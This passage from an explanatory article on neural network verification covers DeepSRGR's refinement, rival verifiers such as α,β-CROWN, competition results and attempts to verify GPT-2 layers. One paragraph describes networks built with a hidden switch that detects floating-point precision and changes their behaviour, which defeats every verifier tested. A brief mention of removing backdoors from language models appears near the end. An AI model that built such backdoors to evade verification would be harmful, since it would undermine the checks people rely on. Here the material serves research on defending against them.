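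*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons that give similar values on sample inputs. These neurons may differ on other inputs, so a DeepPoly proof about the smaller network carries over to the original only if the merged neurons were close enough. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a method that merges neurons with similar bounds and adds intervals to cover the resulting error.

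Merging helps when the verifier is slow and the network has many neurons that do nearly the same thing. DeepSRGR keeps every neuron and weight and changes only the ranges, so it cannot shrink a large network, but it also has no merging error to correct.

DeepSRGR works with a whole region because a single counterexample seemed too hard to construct. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, also says that incomplete methods usually do not supply one. That now looks too pessimistic. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) obtain a candidate with almost no extra computation from a linear bound that the verifier has already computed. The bound is smallest at a corner of the input box, which the signs of its coefficients determine. In the worked example, the bound 0.5·x1 +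 1.5·x2 + 1.5 is smallest at (−1, −1). The real network gives y1 = 0 and y2 = 0.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

To find the neuron most responsible for the failed proof, Li and colleagues combine each uncertain neuron's influence on the result with the gap between its line and the real ReLU at the counterexample. A wider range doesn't always mean a larger gap. In their illustration, a neuron with a range of −2 to 18 has a gap of 1 at the counterexample, while one with a range of −4 to 4 has a gap of 2. Their verifier then splits the chosen neuron into two cases, positive input and negative input, and checks each separately.

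Splitting on the sign of x3 does better than DeepSRGR on the worked example. The difference y2 − y1 equals 2·x2 + 2.5 when x3 is at least 0, and x1 + x2 + 2.5 when x3 is at most 0. Both are at least 0.5, the true minimum. However, every further split can double the number of cases. DeepSRGR avoids this growth by keeping one region per rival label and tightening all its uncertain neurons together, but it can fail to prove a true property that enough splitting would prove.

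The two ideas are compatible, and newer verifiers use both. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), Kotha, Brix and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues had already used the condition that the rival wins to tighten neurons, but object that Yang's solver does not scale to large problems. Kotha's group gives the condition a numerical weight inside the back-substitution. Any weight of zero or more produces a valid bound, so the program can improve the weight step by step on a graphics processor and stop at any point.

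*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler step in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 VNN-COMP. The step takes the linear bound from the failed proof, keeps only the inputs for which it is not positive, and shrinks the input box around them. For a single constraint, a short formula gives each input's new limit. Applied to x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3, it gives x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ −2/3, the same ranges DeepSRGR gets from linear programming.

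## What the refinement proved, what it cost, and how far verification scales

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits. For the main comparison, they used four networks and 50 random images, and chose a radius for each network that they considered very challenging. DeepPoly alone proved 72 of the 200 robustness properties, and DeepSRGR proved 127.

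| Hidden layers × neurons in each | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time (s) | DeepSRGR's longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 781 | 3,384 |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 1,689 | 7,508 |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 6,178 | 23,157 |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 8,960 | 61,760 |

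These are small changes to an image, since a radius of 0.015 is about four of the 255 steps between black and white. It is also unclear how good a result 127 is, because DeepSRGR cannot falsify a property and Yang and colleagues report no search for counterexamples among the other 73. If most of those properties are false, DeepSRGR proved nearly as many as any verifier could.

In a second experiment, the group searched for the largest radius that each tool could prove, using three images on each of seven networks. On a network with six layers of 20 neurons, the radius for one image rose from 0.034 to 0.047, a gain of 38%. On the 9 × 200 network, it rose only from 0.021 to 0.023, and the gains for the other two images were about as small. Gains were somewhat larger, 10% to 21%, on the 6 × 500 network, which has the most neurons. Depth may therefore matter more than width, perhaps because each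 layer adds its own approximation error, but three images per network are weak evidence for that.

Allowing more refinement rounds hardly helped. DeepSRGR took 2.875 rounds on average to eliminate a spurious region, within the usual limit of five. When Yang and colleagues reran the 15 failed cases of the 3 × 100 network with a limit of 20, DeepSRGR proved two of them. Raising the limit to 50 proved no others.

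In the reruns, DeepSRGR settled about 103 uncertain neurons on average in the regions it newly emptied, nearly half of them in the last round. Narrower ranges settle some neurons, which narrows the remaining ranges further, until the region is empty. In the regions that survived 50 rounds, it settled fewer than nine neurons on average, and after the ninth round no neuron settled or switched its lower line. The approximation had stopped improving in any useful way, so the extra time was wasted.

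### Thousands of linear programs per round

DeepPoly took at most 100 seconds per image on the 9 × 200 network, while DeepSRGR took two and a half hours on average and 17 hours at worst, on a 16-core server running up to 96 processes.

Nearly all of that time goes into solving linear programs, two for each input and each uncertain neuron. For the image whose radius rose to 0.023, DeepPoly left 987 neurons uncertain, so the first round for one rival label takes 2 × (784 + 987) = 3,542 linear programs. The image's nine spurious regions took 29 rounds altogether, or up to about 100,000 linear programs. Each program is also large, because its constraints include all of the network's roughly 480,000 weights.

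Exact case-splitting is worse in principle. With 987 uncertain neurons, there are 2⁹⁸⁷ combinations of open and closed neurons, a 298-digit number, and each combination needs its own linear program.

A verifier that splits a problem into cases rarely has to check every one individually, because it can discard a whole group once a quickly computed bound proves the property for all of them. It can also check many cases at once on a graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN processed about 7 million subproblems on the ACAS Xu benchmark in under five minutes. One of their proofs, about a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor, took more than a billion subproblems and about 22 hours.

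### Proofs that ignore rounding

DeepSRGR's argument is sound only in exact arithmetic, and the program does not account for rounding errors. If rounding makes the solver return a limit slightly too tight, the new range can exclude a real counterexample, and DeepSRGR may then report a false property as proved. Such errors are tiny and probably affected few, if any, of the 127 proofs, but nobody has checked.

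Exact arithmetic in the verifier would still leave a second gap, because the network itself runs on rounded numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how wide this gap can be. If a computer adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴, the result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few bits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and on parallel hardware that order can vary from one run to the next.

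Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with a hidden switch. The switch detects the precision or order of operations on the machine running the network and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, even those that handle their own rounding errors correctly, because these still prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic. This attack requires someone to tamper with the network. For an honestly trained network, the main danger is an input so close to a tie between two labels that rounding determines the answer.

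Rounding has also caused trouble in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not count it against a tool that proved the property.

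### Bounding the share of bad inputs

Yang and colleagues also used DeepSRGR for a weaker property than local robustness. Quantitative robustness requires only that a share η of the inputs within the radius keep the label:

μ({x′ within radius r of x : C(x′) = C(x)}) ≥ η

Here μ measures volume as a fraction of the whole region, so every input counts equally. The idea grew out of the mutation-based detector of Wang, Sun and others. Both that detector and the statistical engine in Socrates rely on samples, so they can be wrong by chance. DeepSRGR computes a bound that is certain to hold, apart from rounding errors.

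The bound takes almost no extra computation. When DeepSRGR fails to show that a region is empty, its linear programs have still confined every input that could receive the rival label to a smaller box. The volume of that box is therefore an upper bound on the share of inputs that receive that label, and adding up the volumes for all remaining rival labels gives an upper bound on 1 − η.

In the two-input example from the previous section, the first round shrinks the input region from a square of area 4 to a box of area 1/3. If DeepSRGR had stopped there, it would have proved that at least 11/12 of the inputs, or about 92%, keep their label.

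The spurious region in that example is a triangle that fills only half of its box, so the triangle's area would give a better bound. Yang and colleagues use the box because computing the exact volume of a high-dimensional region is too hard, and random estimates would not be sound.

The experiment used three ACAS Xu networks and five inputs, with five radii slightly larger than DeepPoly could prove robust. DeepSRGR and DeepPoly both analysed each region in 32 equal pieces. DeepSRGR's bound on the share of bad inputs was at most half of DeepPoly's in over 90% of cases, and less than a tenth of it in over 75%.

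Part of this advantage arises because DeepPoly counts a whole piece as bad when verification fails, while DeepSRGR counts only the box that remains inside the piece. DeepPoly's bound is therefore always a multiple of 1/32, or about 3%. Even so, a bound of 0.3% instead of 3% is useful for a system with five inputs, where the region is small enough for its volume to be meaningful.

It means much less for images. If each of 784 pixel ranges shrinks by 1%, the remaining box has 0.04% of the original volume. A network could therefore pass with η = 0.999 and still be open to attack, as with the statistical engine in Socrates.

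### Faster ways to use the same idea

Faster programs still use DeepSRGR's central step, which is to assume that the property fails and tighten the bounds accordingly. Zhou and colleagues compared their method for this step, called complete clipping, with a commercial linear programming solver. Complete clipping gives each constraint a numerical weight and adjusts one weight at a time. It finds the best value for that weight by sorting a list, which a graphics processor can do for many neurons at once. One round took 0.0028 seconds, while the solver took 2.47 seconds even though it was limited to ten steps. The two methods produced bounds of similar quality.

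It is doubtful that this descends from DeepSRGR, and several groups seem to have reached the idea in different ways. Kotha and colleagues cite DeepSRGR, and so does *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), but Zhou and colleagues do not. They describe one of their two clipping methods as a generalisation of Contract-Simple, a 2020 technique that shrinks a set of inputs using one condition on the output. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also repeatedly narrows the set of unsafe inputs.

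The programs that use it do well in competition. α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools in VNN-COMP 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The α,β-CROWN team had just added clipping, which they credited with cutting the running time on some control problems by more than half.

It won again in 2026, against twelve others, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Bak and Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. A deliberately simple entry, which runs an attack and then one kind of bound propagation without splitting, settled 1,551 tasks, so almost half of the track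 no longer needs sophisticated methods.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, nearly 300 times as many as DeepSRGR's 9 × 200 network. That size makes the verifiers look more capable than they are, because some of the tasks for VGGNet16 allow only a single pixel to change.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark offers a fairer comparison. Its networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. Zhou and colleagues proved 131 of its properties, out of at most 168 that could be true, in about 8 seconds each. DeepSRGR took about a thousand times as long on a network at most a fifth of the size. However, the hardware and radii differ, and the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained with a bound-propagation method that makes them easier to verify.

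Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are still hard to verify even at a much smaller scale. The two vision transformers in the competition are deliberately small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the perturbation radius is one grey level (1/255).

### Single layers of a language model

Nobody has verified a complete large language model in this way. In safeNLP, the competition's main language benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that sorts those lists into two classes. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

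The closest attempts concern parts of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. A common way to explain such models is to train a simpler stand-in for a layer and interpret the stand-in. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to bound how far the stand-in can differ from the layer when someone paraphrases the input. The bounds were large, especially in later layers, and attacks confirmed that much of the difference was real. Training the stand-in for one layer with the verifier in mind reduced its bound by about 90%.

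Each of these proofs covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they estimated each layer's possible inputs from samples. To join the proofs, they would have to show that everything one block can produce lies within the set checked for the next. At layer 6, the sets they checked were about five times too small for that.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets slightly further by carrying a set of inputs through GPT-2's first layer and into its second. In the second layer, at a radius of 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of the queries of one type, while CROWN, a close relative of DeepPoly, certified 0.2%.

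Verification is difficult partly because the approximation error grows from layer to layer, as it did in DeepSRGR's deeper networks. Ladner and Althoff find that the resulting sets often become too loose to be useful. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, since GPT-2 has fewer parameters than VGGNet16, but the language models in wide use today are far larger than GPT-2.

### Sun's later work

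Sun has kept working on guarantees for neural networks, but several of his later papers approach the problem through training. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, which Sun lists under 2024, he and Ruihan Zhang argue that there is a limit on the share of inputs for which a network can give a correct and provably stable label. The limit comes from Bayes errors, which are mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes because the same input can belong to more than one class.

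One classifier in the 2026 competition correctly labels about 57% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN could certify about 35% at a radius of 8/255 and ran out of time on only 1.3%, so a better verifier could add very little. Most of the gap comes from images on which the network isn't robust. If Zhang and Sun are right about the ceiling, better training can close only part of that gap.

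In 2025, Sun published *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* with Pengfei Yang and Lijun Zhang of the DeepSRGR team, among others. The method tries to reduce the number of uncertain neurons during training by making more neurons behave the same way for all nearby inputs. DeepSRGR instead takes hours to settle uncertain neurons one by one after training.

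*Correct-By-Construction*, also by Zhang and Sun in 2025, applies a similar idea to individual fairness. Socrates searched a trained network for two people whom the network treated differently for no good reason, while the newer paper makes certified fairness a goal of training.

Another paper from that year, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, considers an attacker who changes the network rather than its input, by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights. A quantized network stores its weights as numbers with few digits and is commonly run in fixed-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues think this arithmetic is promising for proofs that hold on the actual machine, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

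Sun mentions neither Socrates nor DeepSRGR in his research statement of December 2025. Long H. Pham, who wrote Socrates with him, now works with him on removing backdoors from large language models by changing their training.

In October 2025 Sun gave a keynote in Singapore titled *AI Safety through Programming?* He observes in the abstract that research on programming languages has long dealt with specifying what a system should do and enforcing it by design, while modern AI systems often appear "unprogrammable". He asks whether programming can still be a foundation for their safety.

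A position paper he co-wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML that year takes a firmer position in its title, *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*. One way to combine them is to leave the model unverified and check its output, as Sun and several of the same co-authors do in *Automated Program Refinement* (2025), where a language model writes code and a formal calculus guides and verifies it. The older methods of Sun's field suit such a program, unlike a trained network.
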